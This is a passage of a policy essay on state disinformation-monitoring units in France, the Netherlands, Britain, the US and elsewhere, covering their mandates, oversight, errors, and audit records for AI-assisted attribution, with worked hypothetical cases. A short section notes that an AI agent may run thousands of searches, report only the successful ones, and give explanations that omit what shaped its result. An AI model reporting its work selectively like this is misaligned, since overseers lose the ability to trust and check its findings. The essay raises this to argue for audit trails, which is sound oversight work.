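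In February 2026, a new decree replaced both earlier decrees, with favourable opinions from CNIL and the Conseil d'État. It removed the five-million threshold because, Roche said, some operations begin on smaller and more closed platforms. It also lets VIGINUM keep data for longer, so that analysts can follow networks of bots and fake websites that persist for years. Roche said the decree also strengthened the committee's powers and VIGINUM's duty of transparency. The reasons for widening VIGINUM's powers are plausible, but it can now collect posts from a small local forum and store them for longer, so the committee has more to check.

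There is some evidence that VIGINUM applies its rules even-handedly. During the municipal elections of March 2026, it found that a private Israeli company had run fake websites and accounts against La France insoumise, a left-wing party opposed to the government. VIGINUM did not name the company's client, and its deputy head, Anne-Sophie Dhiver, told deputies that the technical evidence did not identify the client or even the client's country (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 69*, 2026).

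A unit that may investigate only foreigners often cannot tell who is foreign until it has investigated. In 2024, for example, VIGINUM detected 259 inauthentic phenomena and linked 174 of them to foreign interference. It examined the other 85, about a third, without establishing that link, and some of these cases probably involved French people.

VIGINUM's limits also do not apply to the rest of the French state. At the same hearing as Dhiver, the foreign ministry's communications director, Emmanuel Lebrun-Damiens, described campaigns in English-speaking Africa that insinuated France was planning coups. The accounts were authentic and used no artificial amplification, so they would have fallen outside VIGINUM's remit. The ministry monitors such campaigns anyway and answers some of them through French Response, an often ironic X account with more than 200,000 followers. Replying in public is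 milder than asking a platform to remove something, but the four criteria do not protect a Kenyan blogger who sincerely suspects France of plotting. In October 2026, EU DisinfoLab noted that France had also created an "information strike force" to defend French companies' reputations abroad, where false rumours may be hard to separate from ordinary complaints by customers and workers.

### A Dutch army unit without a legal basis

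The Dutch army set up its Land Information Manoeuvre Centre in March 2020 to analyse the effects of the Covid-19 pandemic. Its staff followed public posts by and about groups such as Viruswaanzin, which campaigned against the lockdown, and sent reports to recipients that included the police and the national counterterrorism coordinator. The newspaper NRC revealed this in November 2020. The defence minister, Ank Bijleveld, stopped the data collection within two weeks. In January 2023, a commission chaired by the legal scholar Jan Brouwer concluded that the centre had no legal basis for collecting personal data in this way.

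The army had no authority to monitor these people, so the centre's work was unlawful even where its analysis was accurate. Much of that work was reading public posts, which VIGINUM also does, but VIGINUM has a decree permitting it and a committee that receives the results.

The consequence came quickly once the public knew, but it depended on journalists finding out. The campaigners could not have complained about reports they had never heard of. The commission's findings came more than two years after the minister had acted. They were useful for preventing a repeat but of little help to anyone whose name had already reached the police.

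### Britain's units and the people in their files

Britain's Counter Disinformation Unit began in the culture department in 2019 and expanded during the pandemic. It later moved to the science and technology department, which renamed it the National Security Online Information Team in 2023. Ministers decided what it should do, and no statute defined its task.

The government bought some of the analysis from AI companies. It paid more than £1.2 million to Logically, which used AI to track misleading stories, and later signed a £2.3 million contract with Faculty for a platform to analyse social media. According to documents obtained by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, officials described the platform's focus as national security but noted that they could turn it to other priorities. This flexibility is not improper, but it means the mandate has to limit how the platform is used.

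Some people learned they were in the government's files by requesting their own data. In January 2023, Big Brother Watch published a report on this unit and several others that had monitored discussion of the pandemic. The files contained comments by the Conservative MP David Davis and the journalist Peter Hitchens. The Daily Telegraph later reported that officials had also logged posts by Carl Heneghan, an Oxford professor who questioned lockdowns, and Molly Kingsley, who campaigned against closing schools, though none of the four was working for a foreign state.

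The government replied that the Counter Disinformation Unit looked for trends in public material and did not monitor individuals. It also said the unit had a blanket ban on referring journalists' and politicians' posts to platforms, but this would not have covered Heneghan and Kingsley, who were neither. Both statements are compatible with the files, since a report on a trend can quote a professor. But a person whose name and opinions appear in a government report on disinformation will reasonably feel monitored, whatever the report's purpose.

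Hurfurt (2026) argues in *Burnham’s disinformation unit could repeat Covid-era censorship* that the army's 77th Brigade, which specialises in information warfare, drifted from foreign targets to domestic ones during the pandemic, although the public had heard that its work was internationally focused. Hurfurt works for Big Brother Watch, which has campaigned against such units for years.

The most troubling evidence about the successor team comes from the riots of August 2024, which followed the murder of three girls in Southport and false rumours about the killer's identity. Emails that a US House committee published in 2025 show the team drawing TikTok's attention to posts that accused the police of "two-tier" treatment. Crowds were attacking hotels that housed asylum seekers, so the team had good reason to worry about incitement. But the claim that the police treat some groups more harshly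 than others is a political opinion, and people can hold it without a foreign state's involvement.

British accountability was weakest in defining what the units had to answer for. They had no written mandate, so an MP could ask whether monitoring Heneghan was wise but could not point to a rule that it broke. In April 2024, the House of Commons culture committee called for an independent review of the team's work, but its recommendations do not bind the government.

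### The American closures

The US State Department's Global Engagement Center had the clearest legal mandate of the four, to counter foreign propaganda and disinformation. The law that set out this mandate also gave it an end date, and the Center closed in December 2024 when Congress declined to renew it. The department moved some of the staff and work to a smaller office, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio shut in April 2025. Rubio accused the operation of spending millions of dollars to silence and censor Americans.

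The US State Department's Global Engagement Center made mistakes. According to internal Twitter messages that Matt Taibbi published, it sent Twitter a list of about 5,500 accounts that it suspected of belonging to a Chinese operation. The list included accounts belonging to Western governments and at least three CNN employees. The Center also gave $100,000 to the Global Disinformation Index, a British organisation that rated several American conservative websites among the riskiest for disinformation. The department said its money paid for work on foreign material. Even so, a government office that is not allowed to judge American newspapers should be careful about funding an organisation that does.

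The evidence that the Center censored Americans is much weaker. When two states and several social media users sued the federal government over pressure on platforms, an appeals court found in 2023 that officials at the White House and the FBI had probably gone too far, but that those at the State Department had not. In 2024, the Supreme Court rejected the whole case because the plaintiffs had not shown that they were entitled to sue, without deciding whether anyone had censored them. The Center also did some of the work Congress had intended. In February 2024, for example, it publicly linked the African Initiative news agency to Russian intelligence, a year before European governments published their own report on it.

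Congress could judge the Center and impose a consequence, so accountability worked in a formal sense. But closing the Center did nothing for the CNN employees on the list, and it ended the exposure of Russian operations along with the work that critics objected to. An inspector with the power to order corrections or forbid certain grants could have dealt with the mistakes separately.

### New centres in Britain, Poland and Austria

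On 22 September 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a National Centre for Information Defence to "detect, attribute and disrupt" disinformation by hostile states. Martin (2026) reports in *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation* that the Cabinet Office was leading the early work and that the centre's powers were still unclear. Sophie Williams-Dunning, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, hopes the centre will be an agency that answers to Parliament, which she told Martin would be very different from a unit within the Cabinet Office.

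The word "disrupt" most needs a definition. Williams-Dunning points out that VIGINUM has no explicit mandate to disrupt operations, though it reports fake accounts to platforms. Britain has imposed sanctions, seized web domains and used offensive hacking against Islamic State propaganda. If the centre could order or request any of these measures, a false positive would do far more harm than a mistaken paragraph in a report.

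Williams-Dunning also wants the centre to find ways to use the offence of foreign interference, which Parliament created in 2023. Prosecutors have struggled with it because they must prove that a foreign power orchestrated the conduct. The centre risks becoming an easier alternative to prosecution. A minister could publicly link someone to Moscow on evidence too weak for a prosecution, and that person would not get a trial in which to answer the accusation.

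EU DisinfoLab reported in October that Poland had launched a national centre under Paweł Olszewski, a former deputy digitisation minister. Olszewski said that Grzegorz Braun, a far-right politician, and Kamraty, a pro-Russian movement, threatened state security. Braun ran for president in 2025 and opposes the government that Olszewski comes from. Olszewski may have good grounds, since domestic politicians can work with foreign governments. But for voters to tell a security warning from campaigning, an accusation like this should come with evidence of a foreign connection that someone outside the government has examined.

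Austria plans a centre of excellence modelled on the European hybrid threats centre in Helsinki, which mostly does research and training. If the Austrian one does the same, ordinary academic and financial oversight may be enough. It would need much stronger supervision if it began to collect citizens' posts or name people.

### The argument about censorship

British critics and defenders disagree less about the rules than their language suggests. Hurfurt accepts that Russian troll farms are a threat but wants the government's work against them to stay out of domestic debate. The defence secretary, Wes Streeting, has said that the government is "not interested in policing domestic political dissent". In *It's the Networks, Stupid*, a defence of the new centre, Pryce (2026) argues that the centre should leave all genuine speech outside its scope. They disagree about whether a government will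 keep to such a rule without outside scrutiny.

The critics have the better evidence on that question. Dutch soldiers and British officials monitored lawful domestic critics, and people learned of it only through a newspaper or requests for their own files. People in Britain had also heard assurances like Streeting's before. But the critics have not shown that governments routinely got such people's posts removed. Keeping a file on someone is an intrusion, but it is not the same as censorship. Platforms also removed many posts about the pandemic under their own rules, so a removal does not by itself show that an official asked for it.

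Defenders have strong evidence that the threat is real. Burnham told the UN that Russian agencies had forged the branding of 28 British organisations, including the BBC. VIGINUM found at least four foreign operations during the municipal elections, though Roche said they had very little impact. Martin cites a New York Times report that groups linked to Iran and China, and a private Israeli firm, now run influence campaigns with largely autonomous AI systems. Cheaper campaigns are a reason to monitor more, but they do not reduce the need for supervision. A unit that responds with more automation will probably also flag more innocent people.

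Defenders are also right that politicians use the charge of censorship before they have any evidence for it. Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, called Burnham's centre a "Ministry of Truth" within 12 hours of the announcement, before anyone had decided what it could do. In 2022, the US Department of Homeland Security suspended its Disinformation Governance Board, led by Nina Jankowicz, after three weeks of similar accusations. Jankowicz (2026), in *The UK Gets Serious About Countering Disinformation*, supports the British centre and calls the censorship claims baseless. But she faults Burnham for not explaining what it would not do, and for choosing the amplification of far-right narratives as an example. People who already distrusted the government could easily conclude that the centre was aimed at them.

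Pryce's proposal shows how a mandate can widen even when its author means to protect free speech. The centre's mandate would cover Russia and Iran, but also individuals who have tried to manipulate the British public by "amplifying extremist narratives". A foreign billionaire who secretly pays for a bot network is running a deceptive operation, but one who posts inflammatory opinions under his own name is not, however much influence he has. If the centre monitored the latter for his narratives, it would soon be reading the posts of British people who agree with him.

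Some politicians fear the opposite problem. *UK gears up for fight against Russia’s disinformation machine* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, welcomed the centre but warned that it would not address domestic misinformation. She is right that domestic falsehoods can do as much damage as foreign ones, but they are a poor subject for a security body because the people spreading them are usually citizens taking part in politics.

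### Safeguards both sides could accept

A statute could limit a monitoring unit to campaigns that are both foreign and deceptive about who is behind them. Critics would get a rule they could enforce in court, and defenders could still pursue bot networks, forged news sites and hidden payments. The statute would also have to cover cases like VIGINUM's 85, where analysts examine something suspicious and find no foreign link. It could allow a short preliminary check, then require the unit to delete the personal data unless it had found evidence of a link. Analysts would still sometimes read innocent people's public posts, which critics would have to accept, and defenders would lose files that might have become useful later.

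Someone outside the new centre has to check that it follows its rules. Britain already has a senior judge, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, whose inspectors examine how the intelligence agencies use their surveillance powers. A similar inspector for the centre could read secret files and select cases at random. If a random sample of 200 files contained none about purely domestic speech, the true share would probably be below about 1.5%. That would be far more convincing than a minister's assurance, and if the inspector did find such files, Parliament would learn of it without having to rely on press reports.

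The centre could also publish how many accounts and posts it refers to platforms, on what subjects, and how often the platforms refuse to act. Russian operators would learn very little from these totals. The Counter Disinformation Unit could have answered much of the argument about it years ago by publishing the same figures.

People and outlets that the centre names need a complaints body that is cheaper to use than a court and can order corrections. The Dutch publishers listed on EUvsDisinfo got a correction only after they had sued and the Dutch parliament had objected. The complaints body could examine secret evidence on the complainant's behalf, as the oversight body in the Latvian example did.

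Finally, Parliament could set an expiry date for the centre's powers, as Congress did, but give the inspector milder sanctions in the meantime. The threat of closure is a good incentive only if lawmakers have other ways to respond to ordinary mistakes. Including opposition members on the committee that reviews the centre would also help. VIGINUM has benefited from broad support. A deputy from the far-right National Rally praised its work at the hearing in May 2026, even while attacking the EU's plans in the same field.

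These measures would give people a way to find out whether a unit was straying from its remit, though they would not satisfy anyone who thinks the state should never look at political posts or that any disclosure helps Moscow.

### When a model, an analyst and a minister are all at fault

Suppose a contractor's model gives a small Welsh news site a score of 0.93 for belonging to a Russian operation. An analyst with three minutes for each case approves the score and writes that the site is "aligned with" Russia. A minister then tells reporters that the Russian government runs the site. The site's owner has no connection with Russia, but she loses her advertisers within a week.

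The contractor supplied only a score, the analyst never said that Moscow ran the site, and the minister relied on official advice, so each can blame the others. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that nobody seems responsible for the result.

More blame for the minister does not mean less for the analyst. The excuses sound reasonable because people tend to think of responsibility as a fixed amount to divide up. In a hypothetical case, the model examines 1,000 innocent sites and flags 2% of them, or 20. The analyst clears 80% of those, leaving four, and the minister exaggerates the finding on one, publicly and falsely accusing an innocent site of being run from Moscow. Halving the contractor's false-positive rate, the analyst's rate of wrong approvals or the minister's rate of exaggeration would have halved the expected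 number of such accusations. The contractor, analyst and minister could therefore each have prevented the same amount of harm, despite the others' failures.

It is therefore better to ask what each person had a duty to do. The contractor should have told the department how often the model wrongly flags small local sites. If it knew the rate was high and kept quiet, much of the fault is the contractor's. The analyst should have read the articles or refused to sign. But a manager who allowed three minutes for each case made careful reading almost impossible, and is also responsible despite never seeing the file. The minister, not the software or an adviser, chose to say "runs" when the report said "aligned with".

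Organisations often blame the person closest to the machine. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In this example it would be the analyst, who signed the file and has the least power of anyone involved. Dismissing her would look like accountability, but her replacement would have the same three minutes and the same model.

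The site's owner should not have to work out who was at fault. The department accused her, so it should correct the statement and compensate her for the whole loss. It can then recover money from the contractor if the model was worse than the contract promised. Having to pay for the model's mistakes also gives the department a strong reason to test the model before using it.

The minister should answer to Parliament for the wording and for how the department ran the review. This matters in Britain because the courts may be unable to help. If the minister had made the accusation in the House of Commons, parliamentary privilege would have prevented the owner from suing over it. Only other members of Parliament could then have demanded an explanation, and they would have needed to know what the analyst's report said before the minister changed it.

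## Records, audits and corrections inside a monitoring unit

In the Welsh example, the minister changed "aligned with" to "runs", and only someone with the analyst's original wording could have proved the change. A monitoring unit therefore needs records that let an outsider trace a published claim back to the posts behind it and see who made each decision. Intelligence agencies, human rights investigators and open-source researchers have written rules for such records, mostly before AI agents did any of the work.

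### What existing standards demand

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence agencies, sets rules for their analysts in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as directive ICD 203. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, distinguish information from assumptions and judgements, and assess plausible alternative explanations. They should name evidence that would change their conclusion and explain any change from an earlier one.

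ICD 203 also assigns probability ranges to common words, such as 55–80% for "likely" and 80–95% for "very likely". It uses "confidence" separately, to describe how solid the basis for a judgement is, and analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Smith and colleagues use "confidence" for the probability itself, so a unit has to tell readers which convention it follows.

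The *Berkeley Protocol*, from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), is for investigators whose material may end up in court. They should document each step of their work. For a web page, they should record at least its address, its source code and a dated image of the full page. Good practice is to add a hash, a short code that software computes from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. Investigators keep an untouched original, work on a copy and note everyone who has had custody of the material. They should also list the accounts they monitor and justify each one, which might have been difficult for the British officials who logged an Oxford professor's posts.

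ObSINT's *Guidelines for Public Interest OSINT Investigations* (2023) cover work meant for publication. People from groups including EU DisinfoLab, CheckFirst and the monitoring company Logically wrote them, according to DFRLab's *Enhancing Investigations with the ObSINT Guidelines* (2024). Under the guidelines, researchers should keep a log of dilemmas and possible biases, list their software and its limits, and have someone review the findings. They should also publish evidence for and against a claim and justify anything they withhold. The guidelines are voluntary, and a unit faces no penalty for ignoring them.

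Monitoring units use shared data formats to pass findings to other organisations. The EU's diplomatic service records each incident's reach, duration, suspected actor, motivation and techniques in a standard form, as Julian (2024) explains. Many monitors use STIX, a format that cybersecurity teams developed for exchanging reports on threats, and OASIS Open's *DAD-CDM* project is extending it to influence campaigns. Each STIX record has an identifier and a creator, who can later mark it as revoked. But OASIS Open's *OASIS Mobilizes Open Source Community to Combat the Spread of Disinformation* (2023) states that the project will not define disinformation, so two units could exchange correctly formatted records and still disagree about what belongs in them.

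### What an AI agent adds to the file

The Berkeley Protocol requires investigators to record the name and version of any automated monitoring tool and what they entered into it. It says they need not keep all their search results, because doing so would be a burden and prove little. This is sensible for a person who runs thirty searches, but an AI agent may run thousands and report only the ones that worked.

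Even if all 84 claims that Tseng and colleagues' agent tested had been false, for example, a 5% significance test on its own would have let about four through by luck. An outsider who sees only the successes cannot make this calculation. For AI-assisted findings, a unit therefore needs to add:

- the exact model version and settings, because a supplier can change a model without changing its name
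- the full instructions, including any that the software adds out of the analyst's sight, since "find evidence that Russia ran these accounts" may produce a different report from "find out who ran these accounts"
- a saved copy of every post and page the agent retrieved, with the time
- the outputs that software or a person rejected, and why
- the name of each person who approved a step, what they had opened, and how they changed the wording.

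Accountants have a similar list. Kognitos' *AI Audit Trail Requirements* (2026), a software vendor's checklist, describes February 2026 guidance from COSO, an American body that advises companies on internal controls. The guidance calls for records of prompts, inputs, outputs, model versions and human review that are complete enough to reconstruct what the AI acted on.

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or ICD 505, requires American intelligence agencies to audit their AI periodically, register their models and keep data traceable from input to output as far as practicable. Staff must be able to reject what the AI recommends. But most of the directive does not apply to free public tools that an agency uses on the same terms as everyone else. An analyst who pasted a Telegram post into a free chatbot for translation might leave no record, so a monitoring unit should log its use of these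 tools as well. Parts of ICD 505 may also change, because in June 2026 the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) rescinded the 2024 memorandum behind the directive's risk rules and ordered agencies to update their policies.

ObSINT wants readers to be able to replicate an investigation. This is often impossible when an AI agent did the work, because the same instructions can produce different results and the supplier may have retired the model. A monitoring unit can more realistically keep a file that lets an outsider inspect each step without repeating it. The model's own explanation of its reasoning is a poor substitute for this file, since it may leave out what influenced the result.

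### Three hundred accounts and a dam

Suppose a government unit monitors online stories in Bulgaria. Its system finds 5,200 accounts sharing a story that engineers have hidden cracks in a dam above a small town. It flags 300 for posting similar words within minutes of each other and rejects the other 4,900. An agent drafts a note describing the story as a coordinated campaign, probably Russian.

| Decision | Record | Who decides | Threshold | Reason |
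|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a file | The alert, the AI records listed above and the rejected accounts | Duty analyst | 50 linked accounts | A mistake costs only staff time |
| Clear an account | The innocent explanation, with a code in place of the name | Analyst who reads Bulgarian | One credible explanation that the evidence does not rule out | Losing one guilty account barely weakens the finding |
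| Ask the platform to remove accounts | Evidence for each account, and a second analyst's check of a sample | Head of investigations | Two separate signs per account, and no innocent ones in the sample | The platform may not check again |
| Name a state or an organisation | Each hypothesis, its probability and any dissent | Director | 90% | The unit considers a false accusation nine times as harmful as a missed one |
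| Publish | Every draft, with the author of each change | Editor from outside the investigation | Evidence on file for every sentence | Editing can strengthen a claim by accident |

The analyst finds that 40 of the 300 accounts belong to a local residents' group. Its newsletter had asked members to post at eight o'clock, before a council meeting. The software correctly detected coordination, but the members had coordinated openly and under their own names. She clears them, saves the newsletter and deletes her copies of their posts. Their posts are the earliest in the file, so the story started in the town. Someone should now call the dam's engineers, because the residents may be right about the cracks.

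The 40 were easy to recognise because the group has a public page. Worried people who belong to no group would be harder to spot, so a second analyst reads 60 of the remaining 260 accounts, chosen at random. Nine of them, or 15%, seem to be ordinary users, which suggests about 39 among the 260. The unit then keeps only accounts with two separate signs of common control, such as switching from cryptocurrency to the dam on the same morning and using stolen profile pictures. This leaves 120 accounts, and no one in a fresh sample of 60 seems to be an ordinary user. The 120 could still include about four ordinary users, but the head of investigations sends the list to the platform, which closes the accounts.

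Most of the 120 had linked to a regional news site. It shares a tracking code with a second site that another organisation has attributed to a Russian contractor. The analysts also consider a commercial explanation, that someone seeking the repair contract paid for the posts. They put the probability of Russian responsibility at 70%, or "likely" in ICD 203's terms. This is below 90%, so the director does not name Russia in public, but a confidential note to the foreign ministry gives the figure and both explanations.

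The analysts are 95% sure that the news site belongs to the network, and the director agrees to name it. The unit emails the site's owner and gives her 48 hours to respond, but gets no reply. The editor then cuts a sentence about the second site because it would have led readers to blame Russia anyway. In the published report, the unit concludes that fake accounts and a news site amplified a genuine local worry, and says it has not established who ran them.

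### When the finding proves wrong

Five weeks later, the owner sends the unit an invoice from the freelance designer who built both sites and reused the tracking code. The platform's payment records show that an advertising agency ran the fake accounts for a construction firm. Three of the 120 accounts belonged to real people.

The unit should put a notice at the top of the report that day, before it has finished checking. ICD 203 tells analysts to explain what follows if a key assumption proves incorrect, and the unit will save time if its file already does this. Here, the accusation against the site and the 70% estimate for Russia both depended on the shared code, so both fail. The evidence that most of the accounts were fake does not depend on it.

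The owner gets a written retraction that she can show to advertisers. The unit does not know who the three account holders are, so it asks the platform to restore their accounts and pass on an apology with details of how to complain. The retraction should also appear wherever the accusation did, so an unannounced edit to the web page is not enough if the unit announced the report at a press conference.

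Withdrawing the finding is harder because it has spread. The unit's distribution list includes the platform, the foreign ministry, the EU's diplomatic service, a newspaper and a research group. Each has to confirm what it has changed and whom it has told. The unit can revoke its own STIX record, but this does not change a record that another organisation has created from it. The ministry's confidential note needs the most care because the owner does not know it exists and so cannot challenge it, and an official might repeat "likely Russian" for years.

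The entry in the public error register could read:

> We published Report 31 on 3 June and corrected it on 10 July. In it, we wrongly said that a regional news site belonged to a network of fake accounts. The site's designer had reused a tracking code from another client. We also reported three real people's accounts to a platform, which has restored them. We sent our warning to the site to an email address that no longer worked, and treated the lack of response as a reply. We now telephone as well. All five organisations that received the finding have confirmed its withdrawal.

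In its register, the unit should name the people it wronged only if they want to be named. The owner may want her site's name cleared publicly, while the account holders may prefer to be left alone. Recording the cause of a mistake also helps the unit choose a remedy. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the FRC, Britain's audit regulator, distinguishes defective AI outputs from misuse of outputs. In this case, the match between the two codes was accurate, but people drew the wrong conclusion from it, so buying a better model would not have prevented the mistake.

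Someone with no stake in the finding should decide whether to withdraw it. A dispute in Washington shows why. The CIA (2026) announced in February that its director had ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 reports, identified by the president's intelligence advisory board, for failing to meet standards of analysis and political independence. The announcement singled out three but identified no false statement in any of them. Stabile (2026), in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, defends one of the three, on women's role in white supremacist recruitment, and argues that later events supported it. Some of the reports may have deserved retraction, but readers cannot tell from the announcement. A withdrawal notice should identify the sentence that was wrong and the evidence against it. Otherwise, a government could use the same procedure to withdraw a correct finding it dislikes.

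### How often is the unit wrong?

An error register includes only the errors that somebody discovered. ICD 203 requires each agency to regularly evaluate its reports against the analytic standards. These evaluations are worth doing, but they can miss attribution errors because an analyst can meet every standard and still accuse the wrong people.

A unit can estimate what it missed by checking a sample of rejected items. Suppose analysts read 300 of the 4,900 accounts that the system rejected in the dam case and find three that belong to the network. That rate of 1% implies about 49 missed accounts among the 4,900, with a plausible range of roughly 10 to 140. The unit should also sample the 140 accounts that it dropped when it tightened its rules. Sampling works better here than across a whole platform because the accounts in this pool all shared the same story.

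The unit can check its attributions by giving old files to a second team with the conclusions removed. Suppose the teams reach incompatible conclusions in 10 of 50 cases, with one blaming Russia, for example, and the other a construction firm. At least one team must be wrong each time, so their error rates add up to at least 20% and average at least 10%. The true average could be much higher, since both teams may make the same mistake. If the second team answers "not established", it has not contradicted the first, so the unit should count those cases separately. The files should include some cases where the unit decided to name nobody. The unit can also plant files with known answers.

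Court rulings, platform disclosures and leaked documents sometimes show later whether a finding was right. If such evidence has settled 20 of a unit's 200 findings and three were wrong, the unit should publish "three of 20" and not claim a 15% error rate for all its work. The 20 may not be representative, because the people who sue are often those with the best evidence of their innocence, and platforms may confirm only the easy cases. The unit can reduce this bias by choosing 20 findings at random each year and asking platforms and those it named for new evidence.

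Settled cases also show whether the unit's probabilities are accurate. ICD 203 defines "very likely" as 80 to 95%, so if the unit used that term for its conclusions in 40 settled cases, 32 to 38 of them should have been right. This is a good reason to adopt fixed terms like ICD 203's, because a phrase such as "linked to Moscow" gives no probability to check.

A unit could get an excellent record by never accusing anyone. ICD 203 directs analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. *Attribution of Information Influence Operations* (Palmertz, 2025) describes two opposite failings, overattribution (drawing strong conclusions from weak signals) and linkage blindness (failing to connect related incidents). The register should record both failings, along with the number of cases the unit left open.

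### Speed, cost and secrecy

The full procedure is slow, and analysts will object that a campaign can do its damage while they fill in forms. In the dam case, reading 120 accounts for twenty minutes each takes 40 hours, and the two samples of 60 take another 40. But the unit could have warned the town within an hour that a story about cracks was spreading and that it did not know who was behind it. That warning names nobody, so it needs little record-keeping beyond an automatic log.

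ICD 203's requirements vary with a product's purpose and deadline, and the Berkeley Protocol allows a simple screenshot for internal work. A unit could therefore use three levels of record-keeping.

| Output | What to keep | Who approves it | Later audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count or warning that names no accounts | Automatic log and the text as sent | Duty analyst | 1 in 50, at random |
| Confidential lead for a platform, marked as unreviewed | The log, the account list and saved posts | One analyst | 1 in 10, at random |
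| Removal request or named accusation | The full file | As in the dam case | 1 in 5, plus every case that someone challenges |

A minister who needs a quotation may later turn a quick note into an accusation. Nobody should be able to move a finding up a level without completing the file for that level.

Cost is a fairer objection for a charity with three staff. Software can write most of the log, so the main expense is the time staff spend reading, which a small group can limit by making fewer accusations. It could also exchange blind reviews with another group.

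The unit can seal the full file to keep it from adversaries, so the risk of disclosure is not a reason to do without one. When the unit publishes a report, it can also publish a hash of the sealed file. Russian operators could not work out the contents from a properly computed hash, but an inspector who opened the file two years later could use it to confirm that nobody had rewritten the file after a complaint. The hash would not show whether the file was complete or honestly compiled, so the inspector would still need to question the people who put it together.

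A full audit trail can also become a store of innocent people's political opinions. The unit must be able to show why it cleared the 40 residents, but it can do so with codes, the newsletter and a one-line reason. It should set a date for deleting the remaining records and keep a file longer only if someone has challenged it.
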